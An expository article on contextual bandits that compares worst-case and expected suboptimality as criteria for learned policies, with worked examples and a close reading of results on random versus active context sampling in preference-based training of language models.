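# Worst-case and expected suboptimality as criteria for judging a learned policy

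## What are the two criteria, and what do they judge?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation it may face. A dosing rule assigns a dose to each patient, and a language model's policy assigns an answer to each prompt. The learner, the algorithm that builds the policy from data, seldom finds the best action for every situation. Comparing two learned policies therefore requires summarizing in one number how far each policy falls short of the best action across situations. Worst-case suboptimality is the policy's largest shortfall in any situation. Expected suboptimality is its average shortfall over the situations it will face. The two criteria can rank two policies differently, and the data a learner should collect sometimes depends on which criterion it aims to minimize.

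### The setting

In the theory, each situation is called a context, written x, and the whole class of problems is called contextual bandits. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a term for a slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) that a player facing many machines must repeatedly choose which one to play next. In the contextual version, the best machine depends on x. X is the set of contexts, r(x, a) is the average reward of action a in context x, and π(x) is the action that policy π picks there. The learner does not know r.

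In the learning phase, the learner can ask up to T questions, each about one context and one or two actions, and receives a noisy answer to each. In the deployment phase, the policy is fixed, contexts arrive from outside, and the learner gets no further feedback. *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits* (Deshmukh, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of small satellites that carry several magnetic sensors but have the resources to calibrate only one at a time. On some stretches of the orbit, the true magnetic field is already known, so the software can check its choice of sensor and a bad choice does no harm. On the rest of the orbit, a bad choice spoils the measurement and goes undetected.

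In passive context sampling, contexts arrive at random during learning too, and the learner chooses only which actions to try. In active context sampling, the learner also chooses the contexts. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) gives the example of clinicians who deliberately recruit patients with a rare disease or a particular genetic marker. *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization* (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion, in which the experimenter can set the plasma to whatever state seems worth studying. A company that trains a language model on human judgements can also choose its prompts, although most such companies draw them at random from a pool, according to *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues,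 2024). The design specifies what share of the budget goes to each context and action.

How much an answer in one context helps in another depends on what the learner may assume. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) treats each subpopulation, such as an age bracket, as a separate problem. Much of the theory instead uses a linear reward model, in which the reward is the sum of d known features of the context and action, each multiplied by an unknown weight. For a language model, Das and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pre-trained network without its last layer, so that the unknown weights are those of the missing layer. Under the linear model, every answer narrows down the weights shared by all contexts, so it also gives information about contexts the learner never asked about. The confidence width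 is the range of values that the data still leave possible for a reward, or for a difference between two rewards.

### Reward answers and preference answers

With reward feedback, each answer is a noisy observation of r(x, a). Brunskill and colleagues test their method on records of patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much can cause internal bleeding, and too little can let clots form. An action is a low, medium or high dose, and the reward is 1 if the dose was right for that patient and 0 otherwise.

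For many tasks nobody has such a scale. A reader may be unable to put a number on a haiku and still find it easy to say which of two haikus is better. Preference feedback is an answer of this sort: a person sees two actions a and a′ in the same context and names the better one, with some noise. The usual model of the noise is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

P(a beats a′ in context x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, a′))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, a′)]))

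Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r(x, a)) gives the second form. If a is better than a′ by 0.5, then exp(−0.5) is about 0.607, and the labeller picks a with probability 1/1.607, or about 0.62. If a is better by only 0.02, the probability is 0.505. The smaller difference takes far more answers to detect. With n answers near even odds, the standard error of the observed share that favour a is about 0.5/√n. Reducing this error to the probability's distance from 0.5 takes about 17 answers when the difference is 0.5 and about 10,000 when it is 0.02.

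The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every action in a context changes none of the probabilities. Preference answers can therefore show how much better one action is than another in a context, but not, by themselves, how good either action is.

### The gap and the two criteria

The common ingredient of both criteria is the gap at a context, the reward of the best action there minus the reward of the action that the policy picks:

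g(x) = max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x))

A gap is never negative, and it is zero where the policy picks a best action. Worst-case suboptimality is the largest gap over the stated set of contexts:

W(π) = max over x in X of g(x)

Expected suboptimality is the average gap when contexts come from a distribution p, the deployment distribution, which gives the probability of each context once the policy is in use:

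E_p(π) = sum over x in X of p(x) · g(x)

For infinite sets of contexts, a supremum replaces the maximum and an integral replaces the sum. Brunskill and colleagues write the expected criterion a little differently, as the average reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. The two versions agree because the best policy can choose separately in each context. They would differ if the rules of the problem forced every policy to give, say, all patients over 60 the same dose.

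Take three contexts with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and two policies.

| | Probability | Gap of policy A | Gap of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common context | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Uncommon context | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rare context | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| **Expected suboptimality** | | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| **Worst-case suboptimality** | | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Policy A loses 0.02 in every context, so its average and maximum suboptimality are both 0.02. Policy B is optimal in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.5 in the rare context that makes up the remaining 1%, so its average is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and its maximum is 0.5. B's expected suboptimality is therefore a quarter of A's, but its worst-case suboptimality is 25 times as large. Over 10,000 uses, A loses 200 units of reward in total and B loses about 50, but all of B's loss falls on the roughly 100 people in the rare context.

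W depends on which contexts are in the set X, but not on their probabilities. If the rare context is removed from X, policy B's worst-case suboptimality is zero. Readers therefore need to know which contexts X includes to interpret a worst-case figure.

W can also fail to distinguish good rules from bad ones when rewards are coarse. In the warfarin task every gap is either 0 or 1, so expected suboptimality is the fraction of patients given the wrong dose, while W is 1 for any rule that gets even one patient wrong. The best rule that gives everyone the same dose fails 38.2 per cent of the patients in the dataset, yet it has the same W as a rule that fails only one patient among thousands.

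Das and colleagues judge policies by W, as do Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. Li, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning*, extend this criterion to problems in which each action also affects the next state. They measure a policy's shortfall in total expected reward from a given starting state, and they want it to be small for every starting state because the state of a self-driving car or a robot depends partly on what people around it do. Brunskill and colleagues instead judge policies by their average suboptimality. They argue that practitioners are often satisfied with a policy that does very well on average even if it is suboptimal in some rare contexts, and that insisting on the best action in every context may take many more samples.

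Mehta and colleagues credit their worst-case definition to Li and colleagues and to the tokamak control paper by Char and colleagues. But the objective in the tokamak paper is a weighted sum of rewards over contexts, with weights that may reflect how likely or important each context is. When the weights are the deployment probabilities, maximising that sum amounts to minimising E_p.

### Why mistakes made while learning do not count

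Classical bandit theory mostly studies cumulative regret, the sum of the losses over all rounds of play. This suits a website that earns money from every advertisement it shows, including those it shows while still learning. W and E_p are both forms of simple regret, which measures only the loss of the final policy.

Minimizing simple regret conflicts with minimizing cumulative regret even without contexts. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a lower bound on simple regret that rises as the guarantee on cumulative regret gets tighter. Intuitively, a player who avoids losses while learning rarely tries the actions that look second best, and so ends up less sure that they really are second best.

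Cumulative regret is no longer a useful target once the learner can choose its contexts. Brunskill and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which the learner picks the same context in every round. It soon finds a good action there, so its cumulative regret stays low however long the experiment runs, but it learns nothing about the other contexts. A learner could even find a context in which all actions are equally good and stay there. Its cumulative regret would be zero from the first round, and it would have to guess which action to take in every other context. Judging the finished policy over a set or distribution of contexts that the learner does not control removes the incentive to behave this way.

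Treating mistakes in the learning phase as harmless is an assumption that suits some applications better than others. It holds for a simulator, where a bad action uses only computing time, and for the satellite on the stretch of orbit where the field is known. In a clinical trial, the mistakes affect patients. Brunskill and colleagues defend the assumption there by arguing that a trial is short and doctors monitor the participants closely, which would be impossible for the general public over many years. They also accept that other algorithms may be preferable where losses during the experiment matter.

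### Four meanings of "worst case"

Papers on bandits use "worst case" to mean several things, sometimes within a single theorem. In W, the worst case is the context with the largest gap for a fixed policy and reward function.

Theorists also take a worst case over unknown reward functions. They judge a whole learning procedure by the reward function on which it does worst, because the procedure has to be chosen before anyone knows the true rewards. A minimax rate is the best guarantee of this kind that any procedure can give. Shahverdikondori and colleagues define a "worst-case simple regret" by averaging the gap over subpopulations with weights p for each reward function, then taking the largest average over all reward functions. Despite the name, their method does not protect the smallest subpopulation, because the measure is still an average within each reward function. On any one reward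 function, policy B therefore scores better than policy A on their measure. The researchers state that the worst case does not extend to p, since they want procedures that adapt to the population at hand.

Answers are noisy, so running the same learner twice with the same budget would produce different policies. Many guarantees therefore hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ, the failure probability, is the largest share of runs in which the guarantee may fail. Shahverdikondori and colleagues average over all possible runs instead.

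It also matters whether a guarantee's probability applies to each context separately or to all of them together. Deshmukh and colleagues state their goal for one context at a time. For any context that turns up in deployment, the probability of a gap of ε or more should shrink as T grows. Suppose there are 1,000 contexts and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a large gap. Any given context is then unlikely to have a large gap, but fewer than one run in 20,000 produces a policy with no large gap in any context. To bound W, a theorem must cover all the contexts in the same run.

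W measures the largest gap between the best available reward and the reward the policy obtains, which may not occur in the context with the lowest reward. Suppose one patient receives the best available treatment, which yields 0.1, while another receives a treatment that yields 0.4 when the best would yield 0.9. The first patient has the lowest reward, but no policy could do better for that patient, so W is the second patient's gap of 0.5. To capture this gap, Das and colleagues define their criterion as the worst difference in rewards. Preference data fit this definition well because comparisons within a context reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

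The main theorem of Mehta and colleagues combines three of these meanings. It bounds W, for every reward function that meets the paper's smoothness conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ. Lowering δ loosens the bound fairly little because δ enters through the square root of log(1/δ). Going from one failed run in 20 to one in 1,000 raises that factor by only about half. It doesn't follow that moving from an average over contexts to a maximum over them has a similarly small effect.

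Mehta and colleagues state that their worst-case notion is stronger than expected suboptimality under a known distribution of contexts. "Stronger" here refers to what a bound on one quantity implies about the other. It does not mean that a policy with the smaller W always has the smaller average loss, since the two criteria rank policies A and B in opposite orders.

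## In what sense is the worst-case criterion stronger?

If W(π) is at most 0.02, then E_p(π) is at most 0.02 for any deployment distribution p. The reverse does not hold. How tightly the average gap bounds the worst-case gap depends on how probable the worst context is, or on how smoothly the gap varies between neighbouring contexts.

### From the worst case to every average

The proof takes one line. Every gap g(x) is at most W(π), and the probabilities p(x) add up to 1, so

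E_p(π) = sum over x of p(x) · g(x) ≤ sum over x of p(x) · W(π) = W(π)

Expected suboptimality equals worst-case suboptimality, W(π), only if every context with positive probability has a gap of W(π), as happens with policy A, which has the same gap in every context.

For any policy, some distribution reaches this limit. Let x* be the context with the largest gap, and put all the probability on x*. The average is then g(x*), which is W(π). By the inequality above, no distribution gives a larger average, so

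W(π) = max over all distributions p on X of E_p(π)

When the set of contexts is infinite, there may be no largest gap. Some contexts still have gaps arbitrarily close to W(π), and putting all the probability on one of them brings the average gap equally close.

This identity is a basic case in distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that should do well under every distribution in a stated family. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this family an ambiguity set. When the ambiguity set contains every distribution on X, the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst outcome and uses no probabilities. Someone who cares about average loss but is unwilling to assume anything about p would therefore minimize W. The worst distribution changes with the policy, since it puts all its probability on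 whichever context that policy handles worst.

The identity is useful when the data are noisy. Suppose a learner guarantees W ≤ 0.02 in 95 per cent of runs. In each of those runs, the average loss is at most 0.02 for every distribution, including one chosen after inspecting the policy. Separate 95 per cent guarantees on the average loss at each of 100 hospitals with different patient mixes would not ensure this, because they could fail in different runs.

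A bound on W covers only the contexts in X. If X contains 99 per cent of the patients who will arrive and W over X is 0.02, then at least 99 per cent of patients lose no more than 0.02. Kuhn and colleagues state the general result in terms of quantiles. The other 1 per cent could lose any amount the range of rewards allows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that loss is at most 1, so the average loss over all patients is at most 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.03.

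Proving a bound for every context may also require stronger assumptions about the learning phase. In the satellite problem of Deshmukh and colleagues, contexts arrive by themselves, and the proof assumes that they keep providing information about every relevant combination of features at or above a fixed minimum rate. The researchers remark that a weaker assumption might be enough to bound average regret. They chose to bound regret for every context because the satellite needs to choose a good sensor at every time step after learning ends.

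### From an average back to the worst case

With finitely many contexts, an average does put some limit on each gap. The term p(x) · g(x) is one of the terms that add up to E_p(π), and none of them is negative, so it cannot exceed the total. Dividing by p(x) gives

g(x) ≤ E_p(π) / p(x)

An average gap of 0.005 limits the gap to about 0.006 in a context with probability 0.90, and to about 0.06 in a context with probability 0.09. In a context with probability 0.01 the limit is 0.5, and policy B's gap there is exactly 0.5. The gap in a context with probability zero has no limit. W(π) is at most E_p(π) divided by the smallest probability of any context in X.

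Guaranteeing a small gap in a rare context this way takes many answers. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.02 in a context with probability 0.01, the learner would need an average gap of at most 0.0002, which is 25 times smaller than 0.005. In the main theorem of Brunskill and colleagues, the bound on the average shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, a bound 25 times smaller takes about 625 times as many answers. A learner that can choose its contexts would do better to ask about the rare one directly.

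In the warfarin task, the conversion helps only when no patient gets the wrong dose. The dataset has 5,650 equally likely patients, so the limit on W is 5,650 times the share who get the wrong dose, which is the number of patients who get the wrong dose. Every gap is 0 or 1, so W cannot exceed 1 anyway, and a limit of 1 or more adds nothing.

Markov's inequality uses the same average to limit how often large gaps occur. For any threshold τ above zero, the contexts with a gap of τ or more contribute at least τ times their total probability to the average. Therefore

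P(g(x) ≥ τ) ≤ E_p(π) / τ

If the average gap is 0.005, the gap is 0.02 or more in at most 25 per cent of uses, and 0.5 or more in at most 1 per cent. These are the tightest bounds the average alone can give. Kuhn and colleagues give the distribution that attains them. Here, the gap is exactly τ with probability E_p(π)/τ and zero otherwise. Policy B has this form, with τ = 0.5.

But Markov's inequality does not limit the size of the gap. A gap of 5 in one use out of 1,000 averages 0.005, and so does a gap of 500 in one use out of 100,000. Only separate knowledge about the range of rewards can rule out such cases. The inequality also does not identify the contexts where the large gaps occur, so it cannot show that the gap is small for any particular patient.

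### Contexts on a continuous scale

Suppose the context is a patient's body weight, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that any exact weight has probability zero. If the gap is 0 everywhere, raising it to 1 at a single weight raises W from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the average. To learn anything about the gap at one weight from the average, we have to assume that it is similar to the gaps at nearby weights.

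Let the contexts be uniform on [0, 1], and let the gap g have slope at most L, meaning that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. Suppose the gap reaches its maximum W at x*. At a distance t from x*, the gap is at least W − Lt, so it stays positive wherever t < W/L. Assume that W ≤ L, so that the distance W/L is no longer than the interval.

The average is smallest when x* lies at one end of the interval. Anywhere else, the contexts are closer to x* on the whole, and the gap has less room to fall. With x* at the end, the graph of the gap lies on or above a right triangle with base W/L and height W. The average is at least the area of that triangle:

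E ≥ ½ · (W/L) · W = W² / (2L), and therefore W ≤ √(2L · E)

For L = 1 and an average of 0.005, this gives W ≤ √0.01 = 0.1. A gap that starts at 0.1, falls with slope −1 to zero and stays there attains this bound. Because the bound scales with the square root of the average, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 requires an average 100 times smaller.

The condition W ≤ L holds whenever the average gap is at most L/2, so knowing the average can be enough to verify it even though W is unknown. If W were larger than L, the gap could not reach zero anywhere in the interval, and the average would be at least W − L/2, which is more than L/2.

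The limit on W weakens quickly as contexts gain dimensions. With n numbers per context, the triangle becomes a cone whose volume is proportional to W^(n+1)/L^n. Halving the limit then requires an average 2^(n+1) times smaller, which is 4 times for one dimension and 2,048 times for ten. *Long Time Behavior of First Order Mean Field Games on Euclidean Space* (2018), a mathematical paper on games with very many players, has a lemma with the same pattern. For a function with bounded slope, the lemma limits the largest value to a constant times a power of the function's overall size, measured by the square root of its integrated square. The power is 2/(n+2), which falls from 2/3 in one dimension to 1/6 in ten.

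The argument has a more basic problem when applied to policies. The gap depends on the policy as well as the rewards, and a policy can switch abruptly from one action to another. Suppose action a is better than action b by 0.5 in every context, and both rewards are constant, so their slope is zero. If a policy picks b in a strip of width 0.01 and a everywhere else, the average loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, but W is 0.5, five times the limit that the formula gives for L = 1. The formula does not apply because the gap jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the edges of the strip, and no finite L describes that jump.

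Learned policies can easily produce such jumps, because they usually pick the action with the highest estimated reward. If the estimate of a's advantage is too low by 0.49, the policy still picks a and the gap is zero. If it is too low by 0.51, the policy picks b and loses the full 0.5. Brunskill and colleagues point out that the loss of a policy is discontinuous, unlike the squared error in regression, so standard results from continuous optimization do not directly apply.

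But a policy can switch actions in the wrong place without breaking the limit. Suppose a's advantage over b is x − 0.5, so the policy should switch from b to a at 0.5, but it switches at 0.6. The gap rises steadily from 0 to 0.1 and then drops to zero at the switch. The average gap is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 and W is 0.1, which matches the formula for L = 1. The limit holds despite the jump because the gap declines gradually on one side of its peak, which is enough to fill the triangle. The limit fails when the policy switches at a point where the two actions differ a lot and the difference does not fade nearby.

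### When the same policy is best by both criteria

If the rewards are known and the policy may act freely in each context, it can pick the best action in every context without any trade-off. Every gap is then zero, so W is zero and E_p is zero for every p. Brunskill and colleagues call the learning problem trivial in that case.

Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a short proof that the best unrestricted rule does not depend on the mix of patients. They code two treatments as +1 and −1 and write C(x) for the average benefit of the first over the second in patients with characteristics x. A rule that assigns treatment d(x) to these patients scores C(x) · d(x). This score is at most the absolute value of C(x), which the rule reaches when d(x) has the same sign as C(x). Changing the mix of patients changes the weight on each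 score, but weights are never negative, so the best sign stays the same.

When data are scarce, limiting the worst-case loss can require different data from limiting the average loss. Suppose there are two contexts, each with two actions, and the learner has only enough data to find the better action in one context and must guess in the other. A wrong guess loses 0.1 in the common context, which has probability 0.9, and 0.5 in the rare one, which has probability 0.1. If the learner studies the common context, a wrong guess in the rare one gives an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-case loss of 0.5. If it studies the rare context, a wrong guess in the common one gives an average loss of 0.09 and a worst-case loss of 0.1. The learner should therefore study the common context to limit the average loss, but the rare one to limit the worst-case loss. This conflict disappears when the learner has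 enough data to find the better action in both contexts.

More data does not remove the conflict when the policy is restricted. Mo and colleagues note that the best unrestricted rule can be very complicated and that decision makers may prefer a simpler one. A simple rule may not pick the best treatment for everyone, so it has to favour some patients over others. They illustrate this with linear rules, which choose the treatment by which side of a straight line a patient falls on. The best line for one population is not the best for another whose characteristics centre on a different point.

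A smaller example allows an exact calculation. There are two contexts, 0 and 1, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the action is a number a between 0 and 1. The gap in context x is |a − x|, the distance between the action and the context. A free policy would pick a = x and lose nothing. Now suppose that one action has to serve both contexts, as when a clinic can stock only one strength of a tablet. The gaps are then a and 1 − a, so

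E_p = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a, and W = max(a, 1 − a)

| Action a | Gap in context 0 | Gap in context 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The average loss is smallest at a = 0, which is perfect for 90 per cent of uses and as bad as possible for the rest. The worst-case loss is smallest at a = 0.5. Moving from 0 to 0.5 halves the worst-case loss but multiplies the average loss by five. The rewards are fully known here, so the conflict between the two criteria comes entirely from the restriction.

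The example also shows that accepting a higher average loss can protect against a wrong estimate of how often each context occurs. Let q be the probability of context 1. The action 0 has an average loss of q, while the action 0.5 has an average loss of 0.5 for every q. Choosing 0.5 instead of 0 therefore raises the average loss by 0.4 at q = 0.1, but lowers it by 0.4 if q turns out to be 0.9.

When there is a restriction, it is also important to state what the policy is compared with. The expected suboptimality of a = 0 is 0.1 relative to the best action in each context, but zero relative to the best single action for both contexts, even though a = 0 fails everyone in context 1.

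Restricting the policy does no harm if the best possible policy satisfies the restriction. *Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes* (2023) covers this case for a trial whose patients differ from the population that doctors will treat. If the permitted policies include the best one, standard methods still converge to it as data accumulate, even though they ignore this difference. Their estimate of the policy's average performance in the new population can still be wrong.

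### What "stronger" does not mean

The policy with the smaller W is not always better on average, as with policies A and B. In the tablet example, the policy with the smallest possible W has an average loss five times the lowest achievable.

A stronger theorem does not guarantee a better learning procedure either. Suppose one procedure comes with a proof that W ≤ 0.1, and another with a proof that E_p ≤ 0.2. The first theorem gives the tighter bound on both criteria, since W ≤ 0.1 implies E_p ≤ 0.1. Yet the first procedure may return a policy that loses 0.08 in every context, while the second returns one that loses 0.01 on average. Both theorems would hold, because the true loss can be far below an upper bound, and the second policy would be better on average.

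For a linear reward model, Mehta and colleagues' bound on W shrinks like d · log T/√T. They note that this matches earlier bounds for bandits with preference feedback and with ordinary rewards, and conclude that their algorithm achieves "the same performance under a stronger performance metric." This is reasonable as a statement about guarantees, because a bound of that size on W covers every context and so every deployment distribution. But it could be misread as saying that the algorithm's actual worst-case loss is as small as the actual loss of the earlier algorithms on their own measures, which does not follow from the bounds.

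A lower bound strengthens the comparison but leaves it inconclusive. For reward feedback, Brunskill and colleagues explain that when there are many contexts and actions, no learner can guarantee an average loss much below d/√T on every linear problem. Apart from the logarithm, the bound of Mehta and colleagues shrinks at this same rate. But the argument for the lower bound uses problems with a single context, where W and E_p are equal, so it doesn't show how much harder the worst-case criterion is to meet when there are many contexts, some of them rare.

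On such problems, designing for the worst case can weaken the provable bound on average loss. Brunskill and colleagues construct an example with one very common context and d − 1 rare ones. They compare a design that minimizes the largest uncertainty over all contexts and actions with one that uses p to minimize the average uncertainty. The worst-case design uses too many questions on the rare contexts, and its bound on E_p is larger by a factor that grows like √d. Both are only upper bounds, so the true average losses of the two policies could be closer than that factor suggests, or even in the opposite order.

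## Why can random sampling of contexts pass one test and fail the other?

A learner that draws its contexts at random from the deployment distribution asks mostly about the contexts where the policy will be used most. Any single context it misses is probably rare, so a mistake there adds little to the average loss but can determine the worst-case loss. Das and colleagues prove that, for language models trained on human preferences, random sampling can leave a worst-case gap above a fixed constant when the query budget is much smaller than the number of prompts.

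### One misleading context

The theorem concerns a "uniform learner", which draws T contexts uniformly at random and asks a labeller to compare two actions in each. It then fits a linear reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable. The final policy picks the action with the higher estimated reward.

Every context offers the same two actions, a and a′. Let z be the features of a minus the features of a′. Under the linear model, a is better than a′ by z · θ*, where θ* holds the true weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Das and colleagues divide the contexts into a large "good" group, which all share one vector z_g, and a "bad" group with a different vector z_b. In the simplest case there are N contexts and only one is bad. These vectors fit their description:

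z_g = (1, 0), z_b = (−1/2, √3/2), θ* = α · (1/2, √3/2)

Both z_g · θ* and z_b · θ* equal α/2, so action a is better by the same amount in every context. But z_g · z_b = −1/2, so the two vectors point 120 degrees apart, with θ* halfway between them.

Suppose all T sampled contexts are good and the labeller prefers a every time. These answers become more probable as z_g · θ grows, so fitting the model makes the first weight as large as possible. If the weight vector has length at most S, the estimate is S · (1, 0). In a good context, the estimated advantage of a is S, and the policy correctly picks a. In the bad context, it is −S/2, so the policy picks a′. More answers of the same kind do not change the estimate.

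To make this sequence of events likely, set α = 2 ln(N − 1). Then a is better by ln(N − 1), and the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula gives

P(labeller picks a) = 1 / (1 + 1/(N − 1)) = (N − 1)/N

Each question can now break the argument by drawing the bad context or by producing a wrong answer, each with probability 1/N. Over T questions, the probability that either happens is at most 2T/N. So with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the policy is right in every good context and wrong in the bad one.

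With N = 1,000 and T = 50, α is 2 ln 999, or about 13.8, and the probability is at least 0.90. In those runs,

W = ln 999 ≈ 6.9, and E_p = 6.9/1,000 ≈ 0.007 for uniform p

The learned policy's W is the largest possible on this problem, since even a policy that picks a′ in every context loses only 6.9 in each. Its average loss, however, is a thousandth of that policy's. The difference between worst-case and average loss is greater in larger problems. With a million contexts and 50,000 questions, the probability is again at least 0.90, the worst-case gap is 13.8 and the average is about 0.000014.

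The small average loss depends on deployment resembling the pool the learner sampled from. The average loss equals 6.9 times the probability of the bad context, so if one use in ten involved that context, it would be 0.69.

### Why the average is protected

Suppose the learner draws from the deployment distribution and a mistake costs at most G. A context with probability p goes unasked in all T draws with probability (1 − p)^T. Its expected contribution to the average loss through being missed is therefore at most

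G · p · (1 − p)^T ≤ G / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718

The product is small for both very common and very rare contexts, because the learner hardly ever misses a common context and a rare one has little weight. For G = 6.9 and T = 50, the limit is about 0.05 for any p. This limit applies to a single context or a group of contexts that share the same z, so many separate rare contexts can add up to much more.

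*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that shows the same protection in the linear model. The bound applies to a more cautious passive learner, which picks the policy with the highest average reward that the data can guarantee. The bound on its average gap depends on how well the data cover the best policy's average features over the deployment distribution. In the example above, take the features of a′ to be zero, so that the features of a are simply z. The best policy's average features are then 0.999 · z_g + 0.001 · z_b. Less than 0.001 of that vector lies in the direction that the sample missed, so the omission hardly changes the bound.

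### How far the theorem reaches

By the theorem, a bad instance exists for a budget T far below the number of contexts N. This does not imply that random sampling fails on most problems, or that it keeps failing on a given problem as the budget grows. Das and colleagues remark that the uniform learner's performance may not improve with a larger budget, but here that holds only while T is small compared with N.

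After T draws, the probability that the bad context has not been drawn is about exp(−T/N), which is 37 per cent at T = N, 5 per cent at T = 3N and 0.7 per cent at T = 5N. One correct answer from the bad context is enough to repair the policy in this example, because z_g and z_b point in different directions and a single set of weights can fit both kinds of answer. With a thousand contexts, it takes about 4,600 random questions to reduce the chance of missing the bad one to 1 per cent.

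A learner that chose its contexts could succeed with two questions. The features are known in advance, so it can identify the one context that differs from the rest and ask once about each kind. Both answers are correct with probability 0.998, in which case the fit points halfway between z_g and z_b, along θ*.

This direct calculation is better evidence for active sampling on this instance than the general theorems are. The algorithm of Das and colleagues, which queries the most uncertain comparison, has a bound on W of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ measures how little information an answer gives when one action is far better than the other, and it can grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards. With α = 13.8, κ is at least about a million, and d√(κ/T) is about 280 for T = 50. The uniform learner's actual loss is 6.9, so the bound is too loose to prove that active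 sampling does better here.

The proof as given needs rewards that grow with N, because it requires all T answers to favour a. But the failure can still occur when rewards stay at a fixed scale. If a few answers favour a′, the likelihood determines the first weight but not the second. A small penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, then sets the second weight to zero, and the estimate again points along z_g as long as most answers favour a. For example, when α = 2, a is better by 1 everywhere and the labeller picks it 73 per cent of the time. With N = 1,000 and T = 50, in about 95 per cent of runs the policy is wrong only in the bad context, where it loses 1, and its loss averaged over contexts is 0.001.

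At this scale κ is below 10 if the learner limits the length of its weights to 2, so the factor in the active bound is no longer enormous. Random sampling also recovers more slowly, because a single answer from the bad context is less reliable. Even with five answers from that context, most are wrong in about 12 per cent of cases.

For any budget T, we can choose a version of this problem with 20T contexts, and the uniform learner will usually fail in the bad context. So no bound on its W that depends only on T, d and the reward scale can shrink to zero as T grows. I think the most useful reading of the theorem is that a guarantee for random sampling must depend on the number of contexts, or on how rare the important ones are.

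Das and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/√T for every sampling strategy, including active ones. The proof works equally for each context, so E_p has a lower bound of the same order. Like the lower bound for reward feedback, this one therefore does not separate the two criteria.

An existence result also leaves open how random sampling performs on ordinary problems. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) criticize earlier work using W for offering only worst-case guarantees, which ignore how hard the particular problem is. They add that W ignores the order below the top: a reward model that finds the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it swaps the other two. Their own target is to predict the preferred response in every pair. The uniform learner fails by this criterion as well as by W, because it gets the bad context's pair wrong.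 However, their criterion counts a mistake with a gap of 0.001 the same as one with a gap of 6.9.

### How later papers restate it

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, cite the theorem in a footnote to justify choosing contexts actively. They write that uniform selection has a constant suboptimality gap, but do not mention the small budget or the specially built instance. Read literally, this means that random sampling always fails, which is more than Das and colleagues proved. Both groups judge policies by W.

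Li, Qian and colleagues word the claim more carefully, writing that under uniform sampling the gap "may fail to decrease as the number of samples increases." The "may" limits the claim to some instances, though they omit the condition on the budget. They are less careful about the measure, because they then define the suboptimality gap as an average over the context distribution, while the theorem concerns the maximum. An upper bound on W also applies to the average, but a lower bound does not. In the instance above, the average under uniform contexts is ln(N − 1)/N, which tends to zero as N grows.

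### When contexts share nothing

The linear model does some harm in this example because it extends what the learner found in the good contexts to the bad one, where those findings are wrong. If z_g and z_b had been 60 degrees apart, the same estimate would have given the right action in the bad context, even though the learner had asked no questions about that context. Shared structure can replace full coverage of the contexts, but the data still have to cover the directions in which the contexts differ.

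If the contexts share no structure, an answer in one gives no information about the rewards in another. The policy has to guess wherever the learner asked no questions, and under some reward function consistent with the data, that guess loses as much reward as the range of rewards allows. To guarantee that W is well below that range, the learner must therefore ask at least one question in every context, and more than one if the answers are noisy.

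Random sampling is slow to reach the last few contexts, which is known as the coupon collector's problem. With 1,000 equally likely contexts, it takes about 7,500 draws on average to see them all. The table assumes that each context has two actions, the wrong action has a loss of 1, answers are noiseless, and the learner guesses with equal odds in each context it missed.

| Random questions | Contexts missed, on average | Expected average loss | Runs in which W = 1 |
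|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.18 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.025 | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 7 | 0.003 | about 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | about 2% |

After 5,000 questions about randomly sampled contexts, the policy picks the wrong action in about three contexts out of 1,000, but W is still as large as possible in nearly every run. A learner that chose its contexts could bring both losses to zero with 1,000 questions by asking about each context once. With only 50 questions it would do badly by both criteria, because it would still have to guess in at least 950 contexts. It could avoid asking about every context only if the contexts shared structure, so that an answer in one gave information about others.

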